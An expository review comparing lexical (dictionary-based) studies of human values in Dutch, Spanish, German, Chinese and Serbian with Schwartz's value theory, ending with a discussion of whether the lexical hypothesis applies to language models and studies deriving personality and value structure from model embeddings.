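Personality questionnaires provide a way to check whether values are the same across languages without matching the words for them. If status and comfort in Dutch is the same value as social recognition in Spanish, the same kinds of people should hold it. Among the 484 students in the Spanish study who completed the personality questionnaire, more agreeable people gave more importance to benevolence and less to social recognition. Agreeable people in the Dutch study also cared more about benevolence and less about status and comfort. In Austria, Renner found that more agreeable people cared less about profit, though most of his correlations with personality were low.

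The Dutch and Spanish results have other parallels. Extraverts valued love and happiness in both countries. Conscientious people valued competence in Spain, and organization and achievement in the Netherlands. Emotional stability had no substantial relation to any value dimension in the Spanish data. This evidence is more independent than the correlations between value systems, because different people supplied the ratings in each country. It supports matching the dimensions for benevolence and status but can't establish that the matched dimensions are identical, since two different values can appeal to the same kind of person.

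### Tucker's congruence coefficient

To compare structures from different groups of people, researchers translate the words, find those that appear on both lists, and compare their loadings. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If word *i* has a loading of *xᵢ* on a dimension in one language and *yᵢ* on a dimension in the other, the coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \, \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

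The congruence coefficient equals 1 when the loadings in one language are all the same positive multiple of those in the other, and −1 when they are all the same negative multiple. So two dimensions can have perfect congruence even if the loadings in one language are half as large. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the coefficient is calculated without first subtracting the average loading.

This matters for value words because they tend to load positively on everything. In the four-word example from the previous section, the rotated analysis gave one dimension for decency (.89 for honesty and helpfulness, .11 for ambition and success) and one for getting ahead, with the reverse pattern. These dimensions are uncorrelated, yet the congruence between them is about .25 because all the loadings are positive. The congruence between the decency dimension and the general endorsement dimension, on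 which all four words load .71, is about .8, not far below .85, the usual minimum for calling two dimensions similar. A fairly high coefficient may therefore reflect little more than people's tendency to endorse values in general.

Rotation can also make identical data look different. Suppose two teams analyse the same four-word ratings, and only one rotates the result. The decency dimension then has a congruence of about .8 with the other team's first component and about .6 with its second. Neither reaches .85, although the two solutions fit the ratings equally well.

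Researchers deal with this by target rotation, which turns the axes of one solution to match those of the other as closely as possible. The coefficients then show whether the two sets of dimensions span the same space, even if the original axes pointed in different directions. But because the rotation maximises the match, it can produce some agreement by chance when there are many dimensions and few words.

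*German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* compares solutions of one to eight dimensions, using 641 Dutch words and 496 German ones, and reports coefficients for both the original and the rotated dimensions. A joint structure of five dimensions recurred across three different procedures, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on one procedure. However, all three used the same respondents, and loadings could be compared directly only for the 168 words common to both lists, which made up 26% of the Dutch list and 34% of the German one.

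Another difference is that the Austrians all rated their own values, while some of the Dutch participants rated how much each value guided another person. Observers can see how someone behaves but have to infer what matters to them, so their ratings may follow personality more closely than self-ratings do.

### Combining Dutch, German and Spanish

In 2016 De Raad, Morales-Vives and colleagues added the Spanish data to the Dutch and Austrian data. They translated all three lists into English and found 139 shared values, which they could use to calculate congruence coefficients between the languages.

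Those 139 words are 22% of the Dutch list, 28% of the Austrian and 25% of the Spanish. The comparison excludes any value that only one language names or that has no good English translation. These values are the most likely to distinguish one culture from another, so excluding them biases the comparison towards agreement. Translation can also bias it towards disagreement. A Spanish and a Dutch word may have the same English translation but different associations, which would make their loadings differ even if speakers of both languages had the same values.

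The researchers then looked for a single structure across all three languages. Together, the lists contain 1,703 values and the samples contain 1,622 people. Combining the lists in one table leaves two-thirds of it empty because nobody rated the words of all three languages, so the shared words have to connect the samples. For the joint analysis, the researchers reduced the 1,703 values to 413.

They used simultaneous components analysis, which extends PCA to several groups. An ordinary PCA of each group would find the loadings that suit that group best, and these would differ between countries. Simultaneous components analysis requires the loadings to be the same in every group. In the basic version, with complete data, the model for group *g* is

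$$X_g = F_g P^{\top} + E_g$$

*X* contains the group's ratings, *F* the people's scores on the components, *P* the loadings, and *E* the errors, which are the parts of the ratings that the components don't reproduce. *P* has no subscript because all the groups share it. *P* and the scores are chosen to minimize the sum of the squared errors across all the groups.

People in different countries can still have different scores. Before the analysis, the usual procedure also subtracts each country's average rating for each word, so the components describe how people differ within countries. If all Spaniards valued family more than all Austrians did, this step would remove that difference.

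A method that requires common loadings will always produce them, so their existence alone isn't evidence that the countries agree. A useful test is how much less of each country's variance the common solution explains than the country's own PCA with the same number of components, which always explains at least as much. If this loss is small in every country, one structure fits them all reasonably well, but if the loss is much larger in one country than in the others, the common structure fits that country badly.

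The joint analysis gave five common components. The earlier German-Dutch comparison also gave five, but the two results are not independent, since both used the Dutch and Austrian data. Five is fewer than the eight dimensions the Dutch team had kept and the seven the Spanish team had kept. A common structure can leave out a dimension because it is peculiar to one country, because its words didn't translate well, or because it was already unstable. Family and idealism, for example, were the two least stable dimensions within the Spanish data, so researchers could hardly expect to find them more clearly in Austria.

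### The respondents

Many of these results come from students, most of them women. Women made up 79% of the Spanish sample and 63% of the Egyptian one. The Egyptian respondents were all students at the American University in Cairo, a private university that teaches mainly in English. Their values may differ considerably from those of Egyptians who have not been to university.

An unrepresentative sample can distort the dimensions as well as the average importance of each value. In the Spanish data, women scored higher than men on love and happiness and on family, while men scored higher on social recognition and equilibrium. When two groups differ in their average ratings of two words, combining the groups can create a correlation between those words, even if the words are uncorrelated within each group. The proportion of women in the sample therefore affects the correlations from which researchers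 derive the dimensions.

Age could have a similar effect. The Spanish family dimension includes marital life and parenthood, but also a stable job and job security, and "originality" loads negatively on it. For a 22-year-old, these may all be part of settling down. Parents might rate family life quite differently from job security, which would split the dimension in two.

Students in different countries may also resemble one another more than the general populations of those countries do. If so, comparing student samples will overestimate how far whole populations agree. Benevolence and status do recur, but researchers have shown this mainly for a narrow range of people. A study of farmers, pensioners or people who left school early could find the same dimensions or a set that fits them better.

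### Newer work in Chinese, Serbian and English

Estonian, German, Dutch and Spanish are all European languages, as is Romanian, to which Creţu and colleagues applied the approach in 2012. More recent research has studied value words in Chinese, but with different methods. Pan and Huang (2023), in *The development of a glossary of contemporary Chinese values*, derived a structure without collecting ratings of a list of dictionary words.

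They began by asking 952 people in mainland China what was most important to them personally. The most frequent answers were family affection (332 mentions), health (268), money (99), happiness (98) and friendship (95). They then extracted value words from the four volumes of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China*, because they thought a study of Chinese values should include those the country's leaders promote. They also added words from earlier research, including Schwartz's questionnaire. After merging synonyms and removing words that people considered unimportant or seldom chose, they had a list of 76 words.

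Next, 1,814 people each selected the five words they valued most. Pan and Huang took the 33 most popular words, which accounted for just over three-quarters of the choices, and treated two words as similar if people often chose them together, given how popular each word was. A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, produced four clusters: self-fulfilment, self-cultivation, interpersonal ethics and social development. A map of the same data had one axis running from social to individual values and another from means to goals.

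This structure answers a different question from the Dutch or Spanish one. Someone who chooses health has only four choices left, so choosing one value leaves less room for the others, much as centring does. The results also show how much a prepared list can affect the answers. Patriotism ranked tenth when people wrote their own words and second when they chose from the list, while money fell from third to eleventh. The two samples consisted of different people, which may explain part of the change, but seeing a respectable word on a list may also prompt people to choose it. They did not simply choose whatever the government promotes, since only nine people selected "co-building" and three "mutual learning".

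Because Pan and Huang deliberately included official vocabulary, the social development group partly reflects their choice of sources. A psycholexical study of Chinese would start from a dictionary or another general word list, as the European studies did, and test whether such a group emerged. Pan and Huang's sample was also highly educated (about 95% had been through tertiary education), and 64% were women.

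The other Chinese list, by Chen and Ye, is a lexicon without a derived structure, and their selection procedure made a new structure harder to find. They translated the English words, asked native speakers how well each Chinese word represented the Schwartz value already assigned to it, and kept the 1,033 words with above-average scores before expanding the list. A word for something important that fits none of the ten values would probably have scored badly and been dropped.

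Pavlović and Vesić Pavlović (2023), in *The development and preliminary validation of the Serbian value lexicon*, also started from Schwartz's theory. They translated 30 English nouns that Bardi and colleagues had published in 2008, three for each of the ten values, such as power, strength and control for the value of power. They then searched Serbian websites for each word and each of the 435 possible pairs. Words for the same value occurred together more often than words for different values, and the relations between the ten values resembled those in answers to a Serbian survey.

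So some of the structure in people's ratings also appears in the way they write. But the researchers chose the ten categories in advance, so this too is a lexicon and not an independently derived value system. The same is true of the two English lists. Bardi and colleagues used their 30 words to track values in American newspapers over the twentieth century and found, for instance, that achievement words were more prominent in years with more patents. Ponizovskiy and colleagues' larger 2020 dictionary, which Chen and Ye used, has over a thousand words. Its developers tested it on about 526 million words of social media posts, essays and fiction by 182,197 authors.

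## Does the lexical approach describe human values better than Schwartz's theory?

De Raad and colleagues presented their 2016 comparison of Dutch, Austrian and Spanish values partly as a remedy for weaknesses in Schwartz's theory. They argued that a theorist's list overrepresents some values and omits others, and that a fixed framework can't capture what is specific to a culture. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz rejected most of these criticisms and objected to the lexical results.

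### Security and aesthetics

De Raad and colleagues gave security as an example of a value that takes up too much of Schwartz's system. Schwartz replied that its absence from the lexical results is surprising. None of the common components is named after security, and neither are any of their facets (smaller groups of words within a component). The only word that refers directly to security comes 43rd in a component labelled "competence-self-realization". Yet people put safety ahead of other motives when they feel even moderately threatened, and right-wing politicians often appeal to it.

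Much of this disagreement may result from how many items each list has for each value. Schwartz's questionnaire for his 19 values has three statements per value, so six of its 57 statements concern personal or societal security. People answer these similar statements alike, so security shows up as a distinct value. This can't happen in the same way in a language with only a few common words for security, especially after judges have removed synonyms. In the Spanish data, "job security" ended up in the family dimension. Security would also be hard to detect in a safe country where nearly everyone rates it alike. A lexical study can therefore miss a major motive, as Schwartz suspects.

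Aesthetics was the example given of a value that Schwartz's system neglects. Schwartz concedes that it is missing, apart from a "world of beauty" item in his original survey that counts towards universalism, but he doubts that the omission matters. Before researchers in 20 countries collected data with that survey, he invited them to add missing values, and none mentioned aesthetics. He found only one lexical study, the Dutch one, with a component even partly about aesthetics. In the three-country analysis, the word "aesthetics" belongs to a comfort facet of status and prestige, alongside "consumption" and "sexuality". He concludes that the pursuit of beauty doesn't motivate many people, "regrettable as that may be".

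When security barely appears in the lexical data, Schwartz blames the method, but when aesthetics barely appears, he concludes that people don't care much about it. Research on how people respond to threats gives him some independent grounds for treating the two differently. But asking researchers what is missing still relies on expert judgement, which the lexical approach was supposed to replace. Other experts did include beauty. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) describes a 1921 scheme by Eduard Spranger in which the aesthetic person is one of six types, and a recent theory by Valdiney Gouveia that also includes beauty.

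Another way to look for gaps is to let people name their values freely. *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors* did this with more than 100,000 responses to a Finnish web survey, which contained 779,392 answers in 23,552 different terms, including misspellings. The researchers kept the 723 terms that occurred at least 50 times and merged obvious synonyms, which left 472. Many of these had no counterpart among the items in Schwartz's survey. This supports De Raad and colleagues' complaint about the list of items, but a word missing from the survey can still fit under one of Schwartz's broader values.

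### Is the theory a fixed framework?

Schwartz says that his theory describes how values are ordered and was never meant to list them all. According to the theory, any value people name, in any language, will have a place on the circle that reflects which motives it is compatible with. People in different cultures may draw finer distinctions in different parts of the circle, so a lexical study can add values without contradicting the theory.

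This answers the charge of rigidity, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Mapping software will place any word somewhere, so the theory has to predict which values will be neighbours. Schwartz says that the current order, which comes from studies in nearly 100 cultural contexts, can shift at the margins with the methods, the items and historical change. De Raad and colleagues found that Dutch and Spanish values formed circles that differed from his. Schwartz suggests that the true shape may be a sphere, which would look different from different angles. That may be right, but unless researchers specify beforehand which arrangements would be inconsistent with a sphere, the sphere could be used to explain away almost any discrepancy.

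Spirituality is a better example than aesthetics of a value on which the two approaches disagree. Schwartz proposed it as an eleventh value in the 1992 version of his theory but dropped it because, as Hanel and colleagues recount, it did not emerge as an independent value when he examined 40 samples from 20 countries. The Dutch and Austrian lexical studies found a separate dimension of this kind, though the Spanish one did not.

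Schwartz also looked for his own values in the lexical results. When De Raad and colleagues extracted seven common components, six of them resembled power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation. He traced these back through the solutions with fewer components. The counterparts of self-direction, stimulation and achievement had all split off from one component, and those of benevolence and tradition from another. Values that stay together as more components are extracted should have similar motives, and the values in each group are close together on his circle. But Schwartz matched the components to his values by judging their content after he had seen the results. The matches would be more convincing if people who didn't know the theory made the same ones.

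### Do the components mix different things?

De Raad and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), whereas many personality researchers use factor analysis. Factor analysis assumes that unobserved qualities, called factors, account for the correlations between words, and that each word also has some variance of its own. A component includes some of that separate variance. Suppose an analyst examines only two words, honesty and helpfulness, and they correlate at .6. If they load equally on one factor, each loading is √.6, or .77, because the product of the two loadings must equal the correlation. In PCA, each loading is √.8, or .89. Schwartz argues that components are harder to interpret because they can combine words that measure somewhat different things.

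The choice of method matters less with long lists. If *k* words all correlate with one another at *r*, the loading of each word on the first component is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}$$

and its loading on a single factor is √*r*. For 50 words that correlate at .3, the two figures are .56 and .55. PCA also has a practical advantage for large lexicons, because some standard forms of factor analysis fail when there are more words than respondents, as there were in the Spanish study.

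Schwartz's complaint about content, that the components mix different values, is harder to answer. In the joint analysis of the three countries, the facets of each component also load to some extent on the other four. One component covers benevolence, awareness, dedication and virtue, which Schwartz sees as a mixture of universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. He contrasts this with the Big Five, whose facets load almost exclusively on their own factors. But *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* describes personality factors as "collages of more fine-grained components", whose composition varies between questionnaires and languages, so the contrast is less sharp than Schwartz suggests.

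Schwartz's own theory also predicts some of this overlap. If values form a continuum, each component covers a stretch of it, and words near the edge of one stretch will be related to words in the next. Schwartz points out that the four values in the mixed component are neighbours on his circle. That is evidence for the circle, but it also means that researchers shouldn't expect any method to find sharply separate dimensions of values.

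### The cost of comparing countries

To get directly comparable components, De Raad and colleagues had to discard all but the 139 shared words. Schwartz argues that the lexical approach then also imposes a set of concepts on respondents, which is what its supporters criticise in his theory. He doesn't blame them for it, since anyone who compares cultures needs common measures.

The larger joint analysis kept more of the words but still lost some of what was specific to each country. Schwartz notes that for five of the 15 values specific to the three languages, no single common component accounted for half of the variance. One did for the other ten, which is a fair result for a first attempt. Schwartz expects more to be lost as researchers add languages, because the components will have to combine even more disparate material.

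Schwartz also checked the components against established measures of national culture. De Raad and colleagues had compared the three countries on the five components from the shared words, but they hesitated to compare these results with measures that emphasise different things. Schwartz made that comparison, using his own cultural dimensions, those Geert Hofstede based on research at IBM, and those of Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker.

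| Lexical component | Measure of national culture | Relation between the country orders |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Intellectual autonomy (Schwartz) | None |
| | Individualism (Hofstede) | Negative |
| | Self-expression (Inglehart and Baker) | Negative |
| Virtue | Embeddedness, or being part of a collective (Schwartz) | Perfect |
| | Collectivism (Hofstede) | None |
| Pleasure | Affective autonomy, or pursuing pleasant experiences (Schwartz) | Perfect |
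| Spirituality | Tradition (Inglehart and Baker) | Negative |
| Pride and reputation | Hierarchy, or unequal power (Schwartz) | Negative |

Schwartz took this as support for the pleasure and virtue components but not for the other three. He was worried that pleasure and virtue did not emerge as distinct components in the joint analysis, where no single component accounted for even 30% of the variance in either.

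These comparisons are weak evidence. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings will agree perfectly one time in six. In eight independent comparisons, at least two perfect matches would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The negative results are no more informative, also because Hofstede argued that his dimensions exist only at the level of countries, which leaves no strong reason to expect components derived from individuals' ratings to match them. A useful version of this check would need lexical data from many more countries.

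### The circle in Estonian value words

The best evidence for Schwartz's claim about order is the circle that Borg and colleagues found in ratings of Estonian value words that Schwartz did not choose. They analysed these ratings alongside Schwartz's own survey, using both multidimensional scaling and unfolding, a method that puts people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. On a circular map, someone close to benevolence has to be far from power. Borg and colleagues explain the circle by proposing that people look for a compromise position among values that are partly incompatible.

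The researchers could also fit the dimensions from earlier factor analyses into the circle. An idealised case shows how the same data can support both descriptions. Suppose every value has a position on a circle, given by an angle *θ*, and the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. By a standard identity,

$$\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)=\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j+\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$$

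Each value therefore loads cos *θ* on one dimension and sin *θ* on another, and these two dimensions reproduce every correlation. A researcher who draws the circle and one who reports two dimensions can both be correct.

The Estonian result makes it unlikely that the circle is merely a product of the items Schwartz wrote. It can't show that his list of values is complete, because a map can only include the words on the inventory. It also doesn't show that two dimensions are enough. The Spanish eigenvalues give a rough idea of how much a two-dimensional map leaves out. If the first component represents general endorsement, the next two account for just over half of the remaining variance that the seven-dimensional solution captures. The other dimensions may contain the more specific values that interest lexical researchers.

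Hanel and colleagues mapped Schwartz's 19 values together with six groups of values from Gouveia's theory. The layout generally followed Schwartz's circle, but they described the fit as relatively poor. They also let the boundaries between values bend once, which makes it easier to find the predicted regions.

It is also unclear what produces the circle. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to compare the meanings of values, for instance by sorting them into piles or arranging them in space. The results broadly matched Schwartz's model, so people can produce something like the circle from what the words mean. They may think of power and universalism as opposites because they have experienced a conflict between them, or they may have learned the contrast from language and applied it when rating their own values. The circle in the Estonian ratings fits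 both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers would need to observe what people give up when they have to choose between values.

### Which approach predicts behaviour better?

Schwartz ended his comment by challenging De Raad and colleagues to show that their components could preserve what is specific to a culture and also predict and explain people's thoughts and actions better than existing value measures do. Hanel and colleagues' comparison of seven models illustrates how such a test could work, although none of the models came from a lexical study.

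They recruited 271 psychology students at Cardiff University, who completed seven measures of values and three questionnaires about their recent mental health, altruistic acts such as giving to charity, and environmentally friendly habits such as turning off unused lights. The researchers dropped four of the values measures, mostly because the answers were too inconsistent. This left Schwartz's 57-statement questionnaire, Gouveia's survey of 18 values, and a task in which students allocated points to themselves and a stranger. The main analysis included 236 students, 212 of them women.

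For each outcome, the researchers used regression to find the weighted sum of an instrument's scores that best predicted it. *R*² is the proportion of variance that this sum explains. It rises with the number of scores, even if they are useless. With 236 people, 19 random scores would explain about 8% of the variance on average. The researchers therefore used adjusted *R*², which corrects for the number of people *n* and the number of scores *p*:

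$$R^2_{\text{adj}}=1-(1-R^2)\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

| Outcome | Schwartz's 19 values | Gouveia's six groups | Point-allocation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic acts | 14% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Environmental habits | 23% | 8% | 2% |

Next, the researchers added the instruments one at a time, in different orders, to test whether each improved the prediction. Schwartz's values improved it for all three outcomes, even when added after both other instruments. In the main analysis, adding Gouveia's values to Schwartz's never significantly improved the prediction. But in a further analysis that used only scores that correlated significantly with the outcome, Gouveia's group for beauty, knowledge and maturity slightly improved the prediction of altruistic acts. Schwartz's questionnaire may therefore leave out something useful, though this result doesn't show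 that the missing element is beauty.

Schwartz's model did best in this comparison, but his questionnaire had about three times as many items as Gouveia's, and longer questionnaires usually measure people more reliably. Some of its statements also resemble the outcomes, which makes correlations between them less surprising. The largest correlation with any outcome, .48, was between valuing nature and reporting environmental habits. Other comparisons have had different results. Hanel and colleagues cite one in which Gouveia's values had slightly stronger links with reported behaviour, and another in which Inglehart's measure predicted outcomes such as church attendance and life satisfaction more consistently than Schwartz's did.

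To test the lexical approach fairly, researchers would give the same people both a lexical inventory and Schwartz's questionnaire, with similar numbers of items. They would first predict behaviour from Schwartz's values, then see whether adding the lexical dimensions improved the prediction. They should also record some behaviour directly, such as donations, because people who like to present themselves well may exaggerate both their values and their good deeds.

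Some evidence suggests that people can recognise each other's culture-specific values. Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, in *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, compared people's ratings of themselves with other people's ratings of them. Agreement was at least as high for six culture-specific value factors (median correlation .50) as for Schwartz's four higher-order groups (.47). But agreeing about what someone values is easier than predicting what they will do. Schwartz told The Psychologist, "I still tend to be sceptical about relations between values and behaviour", though he thinks that such relations exist.

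### Coverage, order, comparability and prediction

Whether the lexical approach is better depends on what a value system is for. If it is meant to cover whatever people value, a dictionary is a better starting point than a theorist's list. Researchers can still lose that advantage through their choice of words and respondents, as the case of security suggests.

Schwartz has the stronger case on how values relate to each other. He predicts which values are compatible and which conflict, whereas a lexical study finds groups of words without predicting how they should be related. The Estonian analysis supports his prediction with words from outside his theory.

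Schwartz's theory also makes comparison easier, because researchers can give the same questionnaire to people in many countries. Lexical researchers can make their measures more comparable by keeping only shared words, but each word they drop reduces coverage. Schwartz's questionnaire is therefore more practical for a survey of fifty countries. When theorists may have missed a community's values, it makes more sense to start with the community's own words and then see where they fall on Schwartz's circle.

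A lexical study could be worth the extra work if dimensions specific to a culture predicted behaviour that Schwartz's values did not. His values have done well against other theories in at least one direct comparison, but that comparison doesn't show how they would do against a lexical inventory.

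## Why might the lexical hypothesis hold for a language model?

The lexical hypothesis relies on people coining words for what matters to them, but language models learn their words from human writing. English would have just as many words for loyalty if nobody had ever built a language model, so those words are evidence of what mattered to English speakers, not of what matters to a model trained on English text.

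A model can use "chastity" and "piety" correctly even if neither influences its choices. It could also have a consistent preference that people never had a reason to name. Researchers who apply the psycholexical approach to models therefore need a new reason to expect a model's important values to show up in words, and they have offered two.

### Two substitutes for coining words

The first reason comes from *Beyond Human Norms*, the paper that introduced ValueLex. Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue that models get their beliefs and preferences only from training data, where words such as "fairness", "justice" and "efficiency" express values. They therefore assume that the values important to a group of models will appear as single words in the language those models produce.

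Models plausibly learn value concepts from text. A model could hardly predict text about fairness without learning how people use the word. But the same is true of every value that people defend or attack in the training text, including both obedience and rebellion, and learning both concepts doesn't determine which one a model will favour. Training can also instil a value without naming it. If people repeatedly choose the more careful of two answers, a model trained on their choices may become more cautious even if nobody writes the word "caution".

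Biedma and colleagues found that models that were only pretrained showed no significant value orientation, which counts against their own argument. Perhaps such a model can continue text by so many kinds of writers that their values cancel out. If so, a model learns value concepts from human writing but gets its priorities mainly from later training or from the prompt.

The second reason is that researchers can collect the words models use instead of the words in a dictionary. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with GPLA, their method in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*. However the vocabulary arose, a speaker still chooses words from it, and those choices may reveal what matters to that speaker. This is the better argument, because the resulting list can differ from one group of models to another. For example, a list collected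 from models that never mention chastity won't include it.

Ye and colleagues also treat frequency as a sign of importance, so when two value words overlap, they keep the more common one. The studies of trait words found mixed evidence for this in people. Models pose a further problem because their topics depend on the questions they are asked. A model that gets many requests for career advice will often mention achievement, whatever its priorities.

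Most of the words also come from a different model than the ones being studied. Kaleido, which names the values behind a piece of text, supplied about 96% of the 127,407 value labels that went into GPLA's lexicon. For example, Ye and colleagues count a "belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects" as hedonism. The label may well be right, since a hedonist needn't use the word "hedonism". But the lexical hypothesis is about the words that speakers themselves find useful, and here an observer supplies them. GPLA therefore depends less on the lexical hypothesis than on whether the observer labels the text correctly.

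A direct test of either argument would compare the values a model mentions most with the ones it favours when two values conflict. If the words a model uses reveal its values, the two sets should tend to overlap.

### Three ways in which value words can be associated

A value system also needs relations between values, and researchers can mean three different things when they say that two value words go together:

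- **Shared priorities:** respondents who give one value a high rating tend to give the other a high rating.
- **Similar meaning:** the two words mean nearly the same thing.
- **Appearing together:** the two words often occur in the same list or text.

These can differ even in a small example. Suppose four people rate four values from 1 to 5 and then list the values that matter to them.

| Respondent | Freedom | Security | Thrift | Frugality | Values listed |
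|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Freedom, security, thrift |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Freedom, security |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Security, freedom, frugality |
| D | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Security, freedom |

Freedom and security appear together in every list, but their ratings correlate at −1 because the people who care most about one care least about the other. Thrift and frugality mean almost the same thing, so their ratings correlate at 1, but they never appear in the same list because nobody needs to mention both. Grouping the words by list would put freedom with security and separate thrift from frugality, the opposite of grouping them by their ratings.

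Shared priorities can also connect words with quite different meanings. In the Spanish ratings, for example, parenthood and job security belonged to the same dimension.

The Dutch, Spanish and other psycholexical studies of values measured shared priorities, as did the surveys behind Schwartz's circle. Measuring shared priorities requires several respondents who differ from one another, since a single set of ratings contains no correlations. Researchers have to check each time whether the other two kinds of association give similar results, though they often do. In Serbian, for instance, the values that appeared together on websites were related in much the same way as in survey answers.

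ValueLex grouped words by how often they appeared together in models' answers, and then by similarity of meaning. Ye and colleagues tested the first step by assigning each word to the closest of Schwartz's ten values and calculating how often the values appeared together. Apart from the two self-enhancement values, the results generally contradicted Schwartz's circle. This is a reason to doubt that words appearing together indicates shared priorities, but it isn't conclusive, because the circle describes people and models' priorities may not have the same structure.

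### The Deep Lexical Hypothesis

In *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, Cutler and Condon (2022) tried to recover the structure of personality from a language model, before anyone had derived a value system from one. They used 435 trait adjectives that Saucier and Goldberg had studied with human ratings. Their main model, Microsoft's DeBERTa, was trained to fill in missing words and could not hold a conversation.

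For each adjective, the researchers gave DeBERTa a sentence such as "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and condescending personality". To fill a blank, the model computes an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that encodes what kind of word would fit there. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the two blanks and ignored the words the model would have predicted. Adjectives that go with similar words get similar averages, so "condescending" should be closer to "arrogant" than to "gentle".

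The human data form a table with a column for each adjective and a row for each of the 899 sets of ratings people gave themselves or someone they knew. The model's table has the same columns and 1,024 rows, so the researchers could correlate the columns and run a PCA in the same way. However, each of its rows is an embedding dimension rather than a person's ratings. Researchers use this calculation to find shared priorities or traits, but here it measures how similar the adjectives are in meaning and use.

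The two tables agreed quite well. For 75% of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, the correlation had the same sign in both, and most of the other pairs had a human correlation indistinguishable from zero. Before rotation, the first three dimensions had congruences of .89, .79 and .79 with their human counterparts. They resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, though only the first reached the usual minimum congruence of .85. Emotional stability and intellect, the other two Big Five dimensions, barely appeared.

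Cutler and Condon had tried many models and sentences before settling on these, so they checked how much the choice mattered. Seven of eight sentences gave much the same first three dimensions. The choice of model made more difference. Of 18 models, some of the large general-purpose ones came closest to the human results, and one trained on health records did badly. When the researchers gave a multilingual model the adjectives in both English and Spanish, the largest dimension separated the two languages, so embeddings evidently contain a lot of information unrelated to personality.

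One of the seven sentences was about the speaker's in-laws and another about an arch enemy, so it is hard to read the dimensions as a description of DeBERTa's own personality. The dimensions describe which adjectives people would use together, whoever the adjectives are about.

Cutler and Condon conclude that human ratings mostly reflect how the words' meanings are related, and they think the lexical hypothesis predicts this. In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder used a similar idea to criticise personality ratings. They argued that someone who rates a colleague as kind may also tick "generous" because the rater associates the two words, whether or not the colleague is generous. Cutler and Condon distinguish their claim from this one, but their data fit both claims. Kindness and generosity may have related meanings because kind people tend to be generous, or raters may just be going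 by the words' meanings.

### Later work on traits and values

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) reported a closer match to the Big Five. They gave models personal stories and measured the probability the models assigned to each of 100 trait adjectives as a description of the narrator. Five dimensions accounted for 74.3% of the variance, and the researchers matched each to one of the Big Five, including the two that DeBERTa had missed. However, GPT-4 had written the stories from instructions that specified the narrator's Big Five traits, so the analysis was likely to find those five dimensions.

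In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had a small version of the chat model Qwen 2.5 play fictional characters at opposite ends of 385 trait scales, such as joyful and miserable. They recorded its internal activity as it responded to various scenarios, and used the difference in activity between the two ends of each scale as a direction for that trait. The relations among these directions correlated at .77 with the relations among traits in millions of people's ratings of fictional characters, and at .71 when the researchers left out near-synonyms. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure is "latent in language", but they did not test whether the model uses it. The model was also playing assigned parts, so the directions describe how it portrays joyful and miserable people.

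The closest equivalent for values is a study of questionnaire statements, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) computed embeddings for the 57 statements in Schwartz's questionnaire without having any person or model answer them. At first, the embeddings did not show which values conflict. Statements with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because they are alike in many other ways. For example, "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless" are both short first-person statements about how someone works.

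The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the average embedding of all 57 statements from each one. This is the same as centring if we treat each position in the embedding as a respondent, so here too some of the opposition between values may come from the subtraction. After the correction, the relations among Schwartz's 19 values correlated at .74 with those in human answers from 49 countries, and a map of the values was roughly circular.

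The wording of the statements thus predicts 55% of the variance in how people's ratings of the 19 values are related, without using anyone's answers. The questionnaire is public, so the models' training text may have included it along with explanations of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they never told the models that the study was looking for the structure of values.

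The result is also awkward for research on people. *semanticfa* (2026) describes a "semantic theory of survey response", which holds that the meanings of survey items largely determine how the answers are related. It cites Hommel and Arslan (2025), who trained a model to predict these relations from the wording of new items. The predictions correlated with the observed relations at .59 for single items and .84 for whole scales. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) points out that people may answer similar statements alike even when the underlying qualities don't overlap.

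### How people map values as concepts

Similar meaning and shared priorities don't always agree, so it matters which one a study measures. Coelho and colleagues compared the two in the same people. They asked 152 adults, mostly in Britain, to arrange Schwartz's 57 values on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to rate how important each value was to them. The researchers made one map from the arrangements and another from the correlations between the ratings. After they rotated and rescaled one map to fit the other, the match was .74, where 1 is perfect.

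This is good agreement, but it depends on how researchers ask about meaning. When another 129 people sorted the values into piles, the match with Schwartz's model was only .49. The piles mainly separated social values from personal ones, with benevolence and conformity at one end and power and self-direction at the other, instead of forming four groups.

The agreement is also much weaker for individual pairs of values. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pakizeh and others compared how similar people thought two values were with the gap between the importance ratings they gave each. The gap tended to be smaller when the meanings were more similar, but the correlation was only −.26, so similarity accounted for about 7% of the variance. A map that averages over many people can have the right overall shape even if similarity in meaning poorly predicts how one person will rate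 a particular pair.

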